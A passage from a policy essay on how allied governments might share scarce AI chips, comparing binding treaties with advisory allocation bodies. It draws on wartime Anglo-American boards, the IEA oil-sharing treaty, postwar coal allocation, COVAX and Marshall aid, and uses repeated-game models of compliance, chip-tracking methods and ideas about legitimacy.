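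Downs and colleagues are more persuasive on what a compliance rate can prove. Suppose German buyers would get 60,000 H100-equivalents next quarter without a committee. If the committee recommends 60,000, compliance will be perfect but the recommendation will have changed nothing. If it recommends 80,000 and Germany gets 75,000, compliance will be incomplete but Germany will have 15,000 more. An allocating body should therefore publish a forecast of each member's deliveries before it recommends any shares. Even compliance that changes what members do can fail if the numbers are wrong. Chayes and Chayes note that whaling nations once complied fully with quotas set so high that the whale population crashed.

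The argument about depth also counts against a treaty that nobody will enforce, because a legal duty to share chips adds little if the supplier expects no consequences for breaking it. But those consequences don't have to be written into the treaty. *What's left out and why?* examines treaties that lack the expected punishment clauses, and whether members punish violations informally instead.

### The Combined Boards of the Second World War

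Britain and the United States made unusually deep sacrifices through boards that formally did little more than plan and recommend. President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill created the Combined Raw Materials Board on 26 January 1942, with one American and one British member. Under the State Department's *Joint Memorandum*, apparently a draft because the members' names are blank, the board plans the use of both countries' materials and makes recommendations that "shall be carried out by all parts of the respective Governments."

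At a planning meeting recorded by the State Department, Admiral King asked who would receive the board's recommendations. Lord Beaverbrook, the British supply minister, answered, "The President and the Prime Minister." Both leaders could order their departments to act, so the recommendations had a force that those of the Materials Conference lacked. The arrangement needed no ratification, and neither country could have taken the other to court over it.

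The board's members also connected it to the agencies that could act on its recommendations. The first annual report, *Combined Raw Materials Board* (1943), lists William Batt as the American member. He was vice-chairman of the War Production Board, which controlled how American industry used scarce materials. The British member, Sir Clive Baillieu, headed Britain's raw materials mission in the United States and represented the minister of production. Once the two had agreed how to divide a metal, Batt could take the figure to the War Production Board, which issued orders to American companies, and Baillieu could take it to the British ministry. In shipping, the US Maritime Commission and its British counterpart similarly kept the power to direct ships.

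Two more boards, for production and food, followed in June 1942. Roosevelt, in *Memoranda on Combined Production and Resources Board*, gave the food board a right to any relevant information held by either government. He also wrote that British and American food would in principle form "a common pool." An essay in VQR describes the boards' three years of daily negotiation over short supplies.

According to WordDisk's encyclopaedia article *Combined Munitions Assignments Board*, General Marshall insisted that the board dividing munitions answer to the American and British military chiefs. He thought munitions too important to strategy to leave to civilians. Canada asked for a seat on this board and was refused, though it got seats on less powerful ones. If the United States treated AI chips mainly as a military resource, it might want similar military control over an allied chip committee.

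The boards depended on wartime conditions. In January 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada announced that three of the boards would continue until Japan was defeated, according to the State Department's *Work of the Combined Food Board, the Combined Raw Materials Board*. In August the leaders extended the three boards again. By 10 December they wanted to remove wartime trade controls as early as possible, according to their statement published by the Truman Library (1945). The production and raw materials boards closed at the end of that month. An emergency food council with many more members replaced the food board in mid-1946.

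The leaders who credited the boards with hastening victory had created them, and the Allies had so much to lose from defeat that neither government had much reason to cheat. Still, the boards show that a government can make advice effective by deciding in advance that its departments will carry it out. An American president could tell the Bureau of Industry and Security to treat recommended shares as its starting point, though a later president could cancel the instruction just as quickly. The American member of the committee could come from that bureau or from the office that issues priority ratings.

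### The oil-sharing treaty of 1974

The International Energy Agency (IEA) began with almost the opposite design. After Arab producers cut off oil to the United States and the Netherlands in October 1973, oil-consuming countries negotiated the Agreement on an International Energy Program. Sixteen signed it on 18 November 1974 and applied it provisionally from that day, before all had ratified it. This was fast for a treaty, but the embargo on the United States had ended eight months earlier.

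Each member had to keep emergency oil reserves equal to 60 days of net imports, later raised to 90, and prepare measures to reduce consumption. If the group lost at least 7% of its normal supply, members would cut consumption by 7% and start sharing oil. At a loss of 12%, the cut rose to 10%. Another rule let members help a single country that had lost more than 7%.

The sharing formula gave each country a supply right, which was its reduced consumption minus the amount it was expected to draw from reserves. Suppose a group of two normally uses 100 units of oil a day. X uses 20 and imports all of it. Y uses 80, of which it imports 40. The group then loses 10 units:

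1. Both countries cut consumption by 7%, to 18.6 units for X and 74.4 for Y. The total is 93, which is 3 more than the 90 still available.
2. They make up the 3 units from reserves in proportion to their reserve obligations, which depend on net imports. X supplies 1 and Y supplies 2.
3. X's supply right is therefore 17.6 and Y's is 72.4, which add up to 90.
4. If only 15 units are reaching X, while Y has 75 from its own wells and imports, Y must make 2.6 available to X.

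The treaty made it hard for members to avoid a decision. The agency's secretariat would determine whether supply had fallen far enough to trigger the measures. The measures would then take effect unless the members, voting through the Governing Board, rejected them by a special majority within a short deadline, so no single government could block them. Each country had three votes, plus others based on its oil consumption.

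In the fifty years after 1974, members never activated the sharing system. During the 1979 crisis that followed the Iranian revolution, the group's losses stayed below the 7% trigger, but prices more than doubled as buyers rushed to build up stocks. The trigger was designed for a large physical shortage, so panic buying did not set it off. In 1984 the Governing Board agreed to consult on releasing reserves together before losses reached the trigger. Members have used this more flexible approach several times, including in 1991, 2005 and 2011, and twice in 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

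Releasing reserves was easier because it put more oil on the market and let traders send it where buyers would pay for it, so nobody had to order a tanker diverted from one ally to another. Governments could also size each release to fit the disruption.

The unused system may have discouraged another embargo against a single member, or it may have been too cumbersome to matter. The stock obligation clearly mattered, because without it some members would have had less to release, but it was imperfectly enforced. Australia fell below the required 90 days of stocks in 2012 and stayed there for years without losing its membership.

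The treaty also led to useful domestic laws. In 1975 Congress authorised the president to make American oil companies take part in international sharing, and protected them from antitrust claims when they did. A chip treaty could similarly require members to pass laws that let them move allied orders up the queue. A recommendation could include such laws, but a government that ignored it would not be breaking a commitment.

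The IEA's later approach wouldn't work with a stockpile of chips, which lose value much faster than stored oil. A better reserve would be time on running clusters. If allies could free 30,000 chips in an emergency, they could offer 64.8 million chip-hours over 90 days. That is 30% of the chip-hours in the first section's example of a training run, enough to continue a smaller run or keep important services working after a cut-off. In normal times, the owners could use the chips for jobs they could stop at short notice.

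### Which chip promises should bind

The oil treaty's most useful obligation applied at all times, while members handled the quantities in each crisis more flexibly. It makes sense to divide chip sharing the same way, with a standing obligation and more flexibility over quantities in each shortage.

Reporting is the simplest duty to put in a treaty. Each government would report its large clusters, the chips delivered in the last quarter and those expected in the next. A body that relied on voluntary reports would have the least information about the members with the most to hide. Company data could stay in a confidential annex, as long as the body could check it.

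The treaty could also forbid diversion, meaning that recipients could not resell chips to excluded buyers or rent those buyers more than a stated amount of computing power. This would give supplier states a reason to sign. The ban would need to be precise. If members disagreed about whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary counted as an excluded buyer, a recipient could break the rule by accident, and a supplier could use the dispute as an excuse to stop deliveries.

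In return, suppliers could promise notice before they cut off supply. Washington gave only three days' notice of its November 2026 licensing rule. With 90 days' notice, a laboratory that had just begun a 90-day training run on a rented cluster could finish it. Washington would want an exception for emergencies, which could let it suspend one suspect buyer immediately while other customers in the same country kept their notice period. A supplier that cut off a whole country could owe a written explanation and a refund for unused cluster time.

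A treaty is poorly suited to setting how much compute each ally receives. If supply kept tripling each year, a fixed quantity would be trivial by the time legislatures ratified it. A fixed percentage would keep up with production, but it might allot chips to Germany when Germany had no power for them and another ally had an empty data center ready. Quarterly recommendations can account for changes in both supply and each ally's capacity to use the chips.

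Treaty duties and recommendations can also conflict. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, criticise earlier work for assuming that hard and soft law only replace or support each other, when states can also use one to undermine the other. WTO rules restrict limits on exports, with an exception for goods in short supply. Limits under that exception must respect the principle that every member is entitled to an equitable share of the international supply. A country outside the alliance could argue that a government following the club's recommendations had denied it such a share. The government might rely on the separate national security exception, which would be easier for a military cluster than for a commercial one. Lawyers should examine these questions before the body recommends anything.

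### Mixed designs

The most promising mixed design is a binding procedure with advisory shares. Governments would have a legal duty to take part in the process, but not to accept its result. They could follow a timetable like this each quarter:

- **Day 1:** Governments submit claims, with evidence of funding and power.
- **Day 30:** The body recommends shares and publishes its calculations.
- **Day 45:** Each government accepts its share or explains in writing why it won't. A supplier also states which licences or priority orders it will use.
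- **Day 135:** Governments report the chips delivered, and the body compares them with its forecast.

If Washington thought 80,000 chips was too many for Germany, it could offer 50,000 and give its reasons. It would break the treaty only if it failed to answer or submitted false figures. The duty to answer makes refusal somewhat more embarrassing and gives smaller allies a record to use in the next round, but it doesn't secure them any chips.

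A stronger version would make the recommended shares binding unless a government objected within 15 days. Chayes and Chayes describe treaties under which members can change technical rules by a vote that binds everyone, though members often have a right to opt out. The International Civil Aviation Organization can make safety rules by such a vote. An opt-out would suit a hesitant supplier, but that supplier might object every quarter in a severe shortage. The body could discourage objections by requiring a minister to sign them.

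Members could also agree on a binding minimum and recommend how to divide the rest. In the earlier example, A, B and C claim 500,000, 300,000 and 200,000 chips from a supply of 600,000. If each is guaranteed 50,000, 450,000 remain. Dividing these in proportion to the remaining claims brings the totals to about 288,000 for A, 182,000 for B and 129,000 for C. These are close to the ordinary proportional shares, so the guarantee reduces A's share only slightly. The guarantee would matter far more if A later ignored the recommendation, because B and C would still have a legal claim to 50,000 each. But A could make that promise only if its laws let it move orders ahead of existing contracts.

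Governments could run the procedure voluntarily for a few quarters, find out which figures members can supply, and then write only the useful duties into a treaty. The risk is that a supplier becomes comfortable with the voluntary version and never signs the treaty.

### The case for a full treaty

A severe shortage is the best argument for making the shares themselves binding. If an earthquake or blockade stopped most of TSMC's production, American companies would want every remaining chip. Following a recommendation to send some of them to Germany or Japan would require a far larger sacrifice than anything the Materials Conference asked of Washington. By Downs and colleagues' reasoning, a promise most needs enforcement in such a case, which is also when an allied government would most regret having relied on goodwill.

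The United States might accept such a treaty as insurance. When consuming countries signed the oil agreement, any of them could imagine being the next target of an embargo. The risk of losing chip supply is less evenly spread, because American companies design most of the chips. But the United States also needs TSMC's factories, Korean memory and Dutch machines, and it can't be sure which would fail first. A treaty to share the chips that could still be made after a sudden loss would therefore protect the United States too. It would probably be easier to negotiate than permanent shares, since no country would have to give up chips when it signed.

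A treaty could also support long-term investment. German lenders might finance a data centre more readily if its right to chips lasted ten years and survived an American election. Ratification would make it harder for a new administration to claim that its predecessor had made no firm commitment. A small country with nothing to trade would have a legal claim to chips even if it couldn't match the Gulf states' investment offers.

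All this assumes that the main supplier would sign without an exception large enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. Washington would almost certainly reserve the right to put its own national security first, and in a severe shortage it could describe most American demand for chips as a security need. An arbitrator might disagree, but probably not before the quarter ended. As Lipson notes, a state can always withdraw in practice, whatever the treaty provides. The IEA's members had simpler goods to share and large reserves, and they still preferred a more flexible method during disruptions.

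For the shortage expected through 2027, allies would do better to start with recommended shares while negotiating a short treaty on reporting, diversion and notice. Emergency sharing should have a separate treaty, because the risk to Taiwan's factories will remain after chips become easy to buy.

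## When governments follow a recommendation

Whether a recommendation works depends mostly on the supplier state, because it can keep the chips. If an allocating body recommends 80,000 H100-equivalents for Germany, the United States can let American companies buy them instead. The United States might still comply if it expected to lose more in later quarters by keeping the chips than it would gain in this one.

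### What the supplier gains and loses

Game theorists study such choices as repeated games, in which the same players face the same decision again and again. Suppose a supplier that keeps the chips gains c, once. The other members then stop cooperating with it for good, which costs it b in every later quarter. Here b is a net figure, the value of the others' cooperation minus the cost of releasing chips each time. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the supplier gives to a benefit one quarter away compared with the same benefit today. Complying pays if

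bδ + bδ² + bδ³ + … ≥ c

The left side adds up to bδ/(1 − δ), so the condition is the same as

δ ≥ c/(b + c)

If c is 10 and b is 2, the threshold is 10/12, or about 0.83. A supplier with a discount factor of 0.9 values all later cooperation at 18, more than the 10 it would gain by keeping the chips, so it releases them. A 10% chance each quarter that cooperation ends anyway, perhaps because chips become plentiful or a new president drops the scheme, lowers the effective discount factor to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Later cooperation is then worth only about 8.5, so the supplier keeps the chips.

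A 10% risk is not an extreme assumption, because it means cooperation lasts about two and a half years on average, and the shortage may not last that long.

Nobody can measure c and b exactly, but we can say roughly what goes into them. Nvidia earns about the same whoever buys its chips, so c is mostly what American AI companies gain by getting chips sooner, plus the political trouble the US government avoids. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes a Senate hearing in early December 2026 at which Jensen Huang, back as Nvidia's chief executive after briefly resigning, said the highest-end chips should go to American companies. The hearing was about China, but a senator could use the same argument against selling to a German buyer.

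CNAS argues that exporting chips to allies helps American AI companies find enough data-centre capacity. This is a reason to put chips in allied countries, but not necessarily to sell them to allied buyers, since an American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt would serve the purpose just as well.

Belief in a decisive AI lead raises c sharply. Suppose officials think that the first country to train a sufficiently capable model will gain a lasting military and economic advantage, which they value at 1,000. If they also think that keeping Germany's chips raises their chance of training that model first by five percentage points, the chips are worth another 50 to them. Then c is 60 and the threshold is 0.97, so a supplier with a factor of 0.9 refuses. The same belief lowers b, because a government that expects to be far ahead soon also expects to need its partners less.

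The officials don't have to be right, or even very confident, for this to happen. But it depends heavily on how much they think one ally's share matters. If they put the effect at half a percentage point, c is 15, the threshold is 0.88, and the supplier still complies. This smaller estimate seems more reasonable, because Germany's share would be only 8% of one quarter's supply.

### What suppliers can withhold from one another

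A supplier has more to lose by ignoring a recommendation when it also depends on the other members. The United States needs TSMC's factories and South Korean memory, and TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, from the Dutch company ASML. If the United States kept chips recommended for South Korea or the Netherlands, that country could disrupt American chip supply in return.

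Some of these countries could have an effect sooner than others. If South Korea held back memory, Nvidia's output would fall fairly soon. If the Netherlands held back new lithography machines, the main effect would come later, when the factories waiting for them were due to open. At a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, a loss that begins two years later counts for 43% as much. Holding back spare parts would work sooner, but it would also stop factories that supply every other member.

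Washington also needs allied help to keep chipmaking technology from China. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, notes that Japan agreed in 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, although some in Tokyo feared provoking Beijing and losing Chinese customers. The costs of such controls fall unevenly. ASML, for instance, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Park argues that Washington must offset these costs if it wants the controls to last. A dependable share of AI chips would be one way to do that, and it would give both sides a reason each quarter to keep cooperating.

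Congress is moving towards compelling allies instead. The Match Act would make them stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill. If allies have to stop those sales, they can no longer offer to stop them in return for chips.

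A member that makes no essential part of a chip is in a weaker position. Suppose its cooperation is worth 0.5 a quarter to the United States, while keeping that member's share of the chips is worth 10. The threshold is then 0.95, so a supplier with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps the chips. If three more members, whose cooperation is also worth 0.5 each, would stop cooperating too, b is 2 again and the supplier complies. But those three would give up their own benefits to defend another member's share, and each would be tempted to leave that to the others.

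### Coal in post-war Europe

The European Coal Organisation (ECO) was an earlier body that worked by recommendation. Europe was desperately short of coal at the end of the Second World War, and on 3 May 1945 the United States and Britain proposed a forum where exporters and importers could plan supplies. The ECO then recommended to coal-producing governments how to distribute coal fairly, according to *The European Coal Organisation*, from the online European history archive CVCE. Ten governments signed the ECO's formal agreement in January 1946, and CVCE lists thirteen, now including Poland, for the extension that December. The Soviet Union declined to join because of a dispute over German reparations.

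There is good evidence that some of the coal went where the ECO recommended. Emanuel Shinwell, Britain's minister of fuel and power, told Parliament in March 1947 that all coal shipments to Europe by UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency, followed the ECO's recommendations (Hansard, 1947). Most of Europe's deliveries came from the United States, where a committee in Washington divided American coal exports among buyers. Shinwell said in a written answer that this committee made provision for the ECO's figures "as approved by the U.S Government" (Hansard, 1947). So the recommendations guided American exports, but only after Washington had agreed to them.

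It is harder to tell how closely Poland followed the ECO's recommendations. Poland exported 15 million tons in 1946, according to figures an MP gave in Hansard (1947), including 2.2 million to Sweden, 733,000 to Denmark, 596,000 to France and 542,000 to the Soviet zone of Germany. These four destinations account for 27% of the total, and the figures don't include the shares the ECO had recommended. By January 1947 Poland had overtaken Britain as the continent's largest coal exporter, according to *Europe's Coal*, a March 1947 newspaper report.

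Governments also made their own deals. In May 1947 an MP asked what permission Britain had sought from the ECO to buy coal abroad. Hugh Gaitskell, then a junior minister, replied that Britain had notified the ECO of a provisional agreement with Poland (Hansard, 1947). This evidence doesn't establish how often exporters complied. It is strongest for coal that a relief agency or the American government controlled, and weak for other coal.

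The ECO also asked relatively little of its suppliers. Shinwell told MPs in another exchange in Hansard that it divided export surpluses and was not concerned with how much coal Britain used at home. An exporter could keep the coal it wanted and then accept advice on which foreign customers to serve with the rest. It gave up only some choice of customer, so c was small.

A chip body could get easy compliance the same way, by dividing only the chips that American buyers left over. In the earlier example of a chipmaker with a million H100-equivalents to deliver, that would leave 150,000 for everyone else. Suppliers would probably follow the recommendation, but it would be the kind of shallow commitment that Downs and colleagues warned about.

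### Vaccines in 2021

COVAX had a much harder task. The World Health Organization, the vaccine partnership Gavi and other agencies launched it in April 2020 to give all countries fair access to COVID-19 vaccines. It pooled money, bought vaccines and divided them among participants, so it had more power over its own stock than an advisory body would. But it relied on rich countries to voluntarily leave doses for it to buy.

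Gavi (2023) describes the plan for 2021, and Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*, an independent evaluation, give the results. The rounded comparison is:

| Recipients | Planned for 2021 | Delivered in 2021 | Delivered as a share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-income countries | 950 million doses | 833 million | 88% |
| Self-paying countries and humanitarian reserve | Up to 1,050 million | About 125 million | 12% |
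| Total | 2,000 million | Just under 1,000 million | 48% |

Much of the gap in the second row exists because rich countries bought their own vaccines, so not all of it is unmet need. The 88% for lower-income countries makes the result look better than it was, because most of those doses arrived late in the year, after months of small, irregular deliveries. About half of the doses COVAX delivered were donations, which its original design had not included. Partway through the year, according to Gavi's *Joint COVAX Statement*, COVAX still expected 1.425 billion doses, nearly 50% more than it delivered.

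Rich countries had bought vaccines early and in bulk. By August 2020 the United States had deals with at least six developers for 800 million doses, and by March 2021 it had secured at least 1.2 billion. Britain ordered more than five doses per person. COVAX finished 2020 with two binding purchase agreements covering 370 million doses. It paid an estimated $6.75 a dose for Pfizer's vaccine for lower-income countries, while rich countries paid an average of $20.85. No manufacturer admitted to serving COVAX last, but many people whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed thought some had. An allied chip body that bargained for a discount could expect suppliers to serve it last too.

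India then stopped exporting vaccines in April 2021, during a deadly second wave of infections. COVAX had expected the Serum Institute of India to supply 64% of its doses in the first five months of the year. Gavi had paid the institute $300 million in advance, partly to build capacity for poorer countries. Most of the institute's doses stayed in India, where they made up over 80% of those given in 2021. Paying a foreign factory in advance doesn't secure its output if the host government badly needs the supply.

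A second evaluation, RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), attributes the supply shortage before 2022 primarily to COVAX's heavy dependence on a single source. Cooper and colleagues put more weight on rich countries' purchases. The two explanations are compatible, because COVAX could have replaced the Indian doses more easily if other manufacturers had not already sold so much of their output.

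In terms of the repeated game, c was very large because a leader who sent vaccines abroad while voters were dying at home risked losing office. Most of the countries that relied on COVAX also had little to withhold in return. Rich countries became much more generous once they had ordered more doses than they needed. Chips are usually less urgent than vaccines were, but if a government came to see them as essential to its survival, the Indian and American responses would be a better guide to its behaviour than the ECO.

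### Few members, open figures and power over companies

A joint response to a refusal is more likely in a small group. In a group of five, each member can see that the response may fail without its help. COVAX had 193 participants, few of which could have changed a supplier's behaviour alone. The ECO had 13 members, and the Materials Conference's committees had between 11 and 16. The comparison is only suggestive, because COVAX's participants also differed far more in wealth. A chip body would need at least the countries that control essential parts of the supply chain. Each further recipient would add another claim on the chips. Unless it also had something to offer, it would increase what members give up by complying without adding much to b.

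Members can respond to a refusal only if they can see it. If a body publishes both recommended shares and deliveries, anyone can calculate the shortfall. Britain's table of its Conference allocations made this possible in November 1951. The ECO published production figures by country within about two months, but one MP still complained of a "lack of public information" about its work, according to Hansard (1947).

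COVAX began issuing fortnightly data briefs only in March 2022, after the worst of the shortage. Its confidentiality agreements with manufacturers also kept it from publishing much about individual deals. Gavi now wants vaccine makers to disclose their order books in future shortages, so that others can tell when poorer countries are losing their places in the queue. Chipmakers treat their order books as commercial secrets, and would probably be more willing to show them to an auditor than to a committee of governments.

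A willing government must also be able to direct its companies. In the coal shortage, an official committee was already dividing American exports, so it could use the ECO's figures to do this. Most of COVAX's contracts had no enforceable delivery dates, and it had little recourse when doses came late. The American government had more influence. In June 2021 it arranged for Pfizer to make 500 million doses for COVAX, and in September it doubled that number, making the deal COVAX's largest single source of doses.

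India also used state power when it halted exports, but it did so in a way that worked against compliance, and Washington could use the Defense Production Act in the same way. A government with power over companies can use it to comply with a recommendation, but whether it does depends on what it stands to gain or lose.

### How long members expect to need one another

Even a patient supplier has less reason to comply when the shortage is about to end. Suppose everyone knows that cooperation will last only five more quarters after this one. With b at 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, those quarters are worth about 7.4 today, less than chips worth 10, so the supplier keeps the chips. A firm end date also weakens cooperation earlier. The members know that the supplier will keep its chips in the last quarter, when nobody can punish it later, so they have less reason to cooperate in the quarter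 before, and so on back to the present.

Governments are more likely to follow a recommendation when they don't know when the shortage will end, provided it isn't likely to end soon. If the chip shortage lasts through 2027, a body that starts early that year can count on perhaps four quarters of it. Shortages can also end abruptly, as the one in COVID-19 vaccines did. COVAX missed its 2021 target by half and began 2022 with far more vaccine on order than its members wanted.

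A body can give its members more reason to keep their word by giving them work to do together after the shortage. In May 1947, governments in the new UN Economic Commission for Europe unanimously recommended that it take over the ECO's functions by the end of the year (Hansard, 1947). An exporter that broke its word in the ECO's last months would have met many of the same governments in the Commission. Members of a chip body could also expect to keep working together on memory supply, chip smuggling or the next shortage.

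### What monitoring can show

Customs and licensing records can show how many chips cross a border, but they become less useful as chips change hands. In *Covert Compute*, a report from the American non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, some valuable shipments had no recorded weight, freight cost or insurance, and C4ADS could count only shipments whose records named the chips.

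C4ADS found $13.4 million worth of chips over four years on one route, through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia. That is some 440 chips at about $30,000 each, the average price in another of its samples. One estimate is that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 by all routes. The method can establish that a route exists, but not how many chips are moved along it.

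Company reports fill some of the gaps, because chipmakers know what they sold and data-centre operators know what they installed. But a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre, so Nvidia's list of direct customers is a poor guide to where its chips end up.

An allied body would find it easier to track chips than an investigator tracing smugglers, because a recipient has good reason to report missing chips. If the United States reported shipping 80,000 H100-equivalents to Germany and Germany reported 62,000 installed, the body would ask about the other 18,000. They might be in a warehouse, on a ship, or in an American-owned data centre in Frankfurt that Germany didn't count.

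Checking where the chips are would help most with resale. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had studied the options with two colleagues. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and timed signals met all four criteria, which ruled out inspections by mail or video, inventory software, satellite positioning and methods based on network connections. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

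Belfield's plan for tracking chips included the same kind of timed signal. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip between a trusted server and the chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. A server in Berlin could confirm that a chip wasn't in Beijing, but an allied body might want to know whether it was in Germany or the Netherlands, and that would require other servers as well.

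As of early December 2026, no American law required such checks, but the Chip Security Act would require them for exported AI chips. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), and by December it was due to go into the same defence bill as the Match Act. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It also lets the department accept periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of signals from the chip. If Congress passed that version in December, the checks might not begin until the end of 2027, when the shortage could be easing.

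The industry disputes whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored it, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). That may work for a criminal investigation, but allies would resent finding such devices in servers they had bought openly.

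None of these methods shows what a chip is doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. Its location would be the same in both cases. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread.

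If a body recommended 80,000 H100-equivalents to train a German research model and the buyer used them to run a chatbot instead, the body could not tell from customs records, company sales figures or location checks. It could ask the operator for usage logs, but a government that insisted on secrecy for military work would refuse. The body could more realistically judge compliance by deliveries and treat governments' claims about use as unverified.

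### Responding to a refusal

The mildest response is to ask for reasons and publish the shortfall. COVAX mostly avoided public criticism until late 2021, because it needed money from rich governments and doses from manufacturers. Cooper and colleagues think more openness would probably have had some effect on vaccine companies, which care about their reputations. Senior Gavi staff disagreed, and doubted that criticism would move rich governments under pressure to protect their own people first. The staff are probably right about governments in an emergency. In a milder shortage, publicity might have more effect, especially on a supplier that wants allies to keep building on its technology.

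Members can also replace the missing chips. The body could add a shortfall of 30,000 H100-equivalents to the next quarter's recommendation, or ask other members to lend time on their clusters until the chips arrive. COVAX replaced many of its lost Indian doses with donations and new contracts. Replacing the chips helps the recipient without punishing anyone, though a supplier may refuse more readily if it knows someone else will supply them.

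A recipient that takes too much is easier to deal with than a supplier. If it buys 20,000 more chips than it is entitled to, the body can deduct 20,000 from its next entitlement. The body could do the same to a supplier only if it also allocated something the supplier needs. The United States has little to lose from a smaller recommended share of American-designed chips, but it might care about its share of Korean memory. If the body allocated both, each large supplier would have a share of its own to protect.

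Partners can also temporarily withdraw favours they were never obliged to grant, such as help with American export controls. With c at 10, b at 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the suspension must last at least eight quarters before the supplier loses more than it gained. In those two years, the shortage could end and relations between the members could weaken. If the body had asked for a smaller sacrifice, with c at 4, three quarters would be enough.

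Harsh retaliation is especially dangerous when monitoring is poor. A late shipment can look like a refusal, as Britain's temporary molybdenum shortfall might have in 1951. Suppose members permanently end cooperation whenever they see a shortfall, and each quarter there is a 10% chance that they mistake an ordinary delay for a refusal. The supplier's discount factor then drops from 0.9 to 0.81, as it did when cooperation might end for other reasons, and an honest supplier no longer gains by complying. Ignoring small shortfalls and judging deliveries over two quarters would be safer.

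Retaliation can also spread. If the United States kept Germany's chips and the Netherlands responded by delaying lithography machines, Washington could tighten chip licences or use American companies' control of design software against the Dutch. Recipients affected by the dispute would then seek private deals. Many COVAX members did this when deliveries were slow, which weakened COVAX's bargaining position with manufacturers. Members can limit the damage by not letting a dispute over one good affect how they share others. The Materials Conference still allocated copper to Australia a few months after Australia had refused to share its wool.

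## What makes an allocating body legitimate

An advisory body depends more than a treaty organisation does on legitimacy, meaning acceptance by those affected. A government may obey a treaty it thinks unfair because breaking it has legal consequences. Ignoring a recommendation has none, so each government has to find its share fair enough to accept, and then defend it to its own companies and voters.

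Legitimacy can also reduce what a supplier gains by refusing. In the earlier example, a supplier kept its chips because keeping them was worth 10 to it and later cooperation was worth only about 8.5. Part of the 10 came from avoiding political trouble at home. If the public thought the division was fair and the gain from refusing fell to 8, the supplier would release the chips. But fairness would make little difference to officials who put that gain at 60 because they expected the chips to help them win a decisive lead in AI.

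### Participation, procedure and results

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who wrote mostly about the European Union, distinguished two grounds for accepting an institution's decisions. Input legitimacy comes from taking part in those decisions, directly or through elected representatives. Output legitimacy comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt, an American scholar of the EU, later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the procedure between participation and results. It depends on whether officials follow known rules, give reasons, listen to the people affected and answer for their mistakes.

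A body that allocates chips could do well on one of these grounds and badly on another. Washington and Tokyo could privately agree on a division that gave every ally a usable cluster, which would be a good result, but the other allies would have had no part in the decision. Debating every share in public among 35 governments would let them all take part, but the result would be useless if the chips had gone to other buyers by the time they finished.

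Schmidt argues that strong participation can partly make up for weak results, and strong results for weak participation, but that good procedure makes up for much less. Bad procedure, such as favouritism or secret deals, can discredit an otherwise sound decision. This matters for a chip body because its results will probably disappoint. In a shortage, most members get less than they asked for, and they may disagree about what counts as success. A supplier might be satisfied if no chips reached China, while a recipient would look at how many chips it had installed.

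### How Europe divided Marshall aid

The best test of these ideas is the Marshall Plan, the American programme that helped rebuild Western Europe from 1948. Congress provided the money, but the United States asked the recipients to recommend how to divide it. They did this through the OEEC, the organisation that later lent staff to the International Materials Conference.

At first, every government lobbied in Washington for the largest share of Marshall Plan aid it could get. According to *Oral History Interview with Baron Jean-Charles Snoy* (Brooks, 1964), this ended in July 1948, when Averell Harriman, the plan's chief representative in Europe, told Snoy to stop "this undignified lobbying" or get nothing. Snoy was the Belgian official who chaired the OEEC's council below ministerial level. The recipients had to agree unanimously on a division, so they began to open their books to one another.

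Sir Edmund Hall-Patch, the British chairman of the OEEC's executive committee, had earlier resisted when Harriman demanded that governments reveal their whole financial position to the United States. He didn't want a client-banker relationship, according to Brooks's notes of a conversation with him (*Sir Edmund Hall-Patch Oral History Interview*, 1964). Showing the figures to other recipients was evidently easier to accept than showing them to the donor. Allies might likewise tell one another about their clusters more readily than they would tell the US Commerce Department.

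#### The drafting

Subcommittees first wrote reports on each country's needs. The executive committee then gave these reports, some unfinished, to Snoy and Robert Marjolin, the French economist who was the OEEC's secretary-general. The two men added their own recommendations. Hall-Patch said they could do this because every other delegation trusted them.

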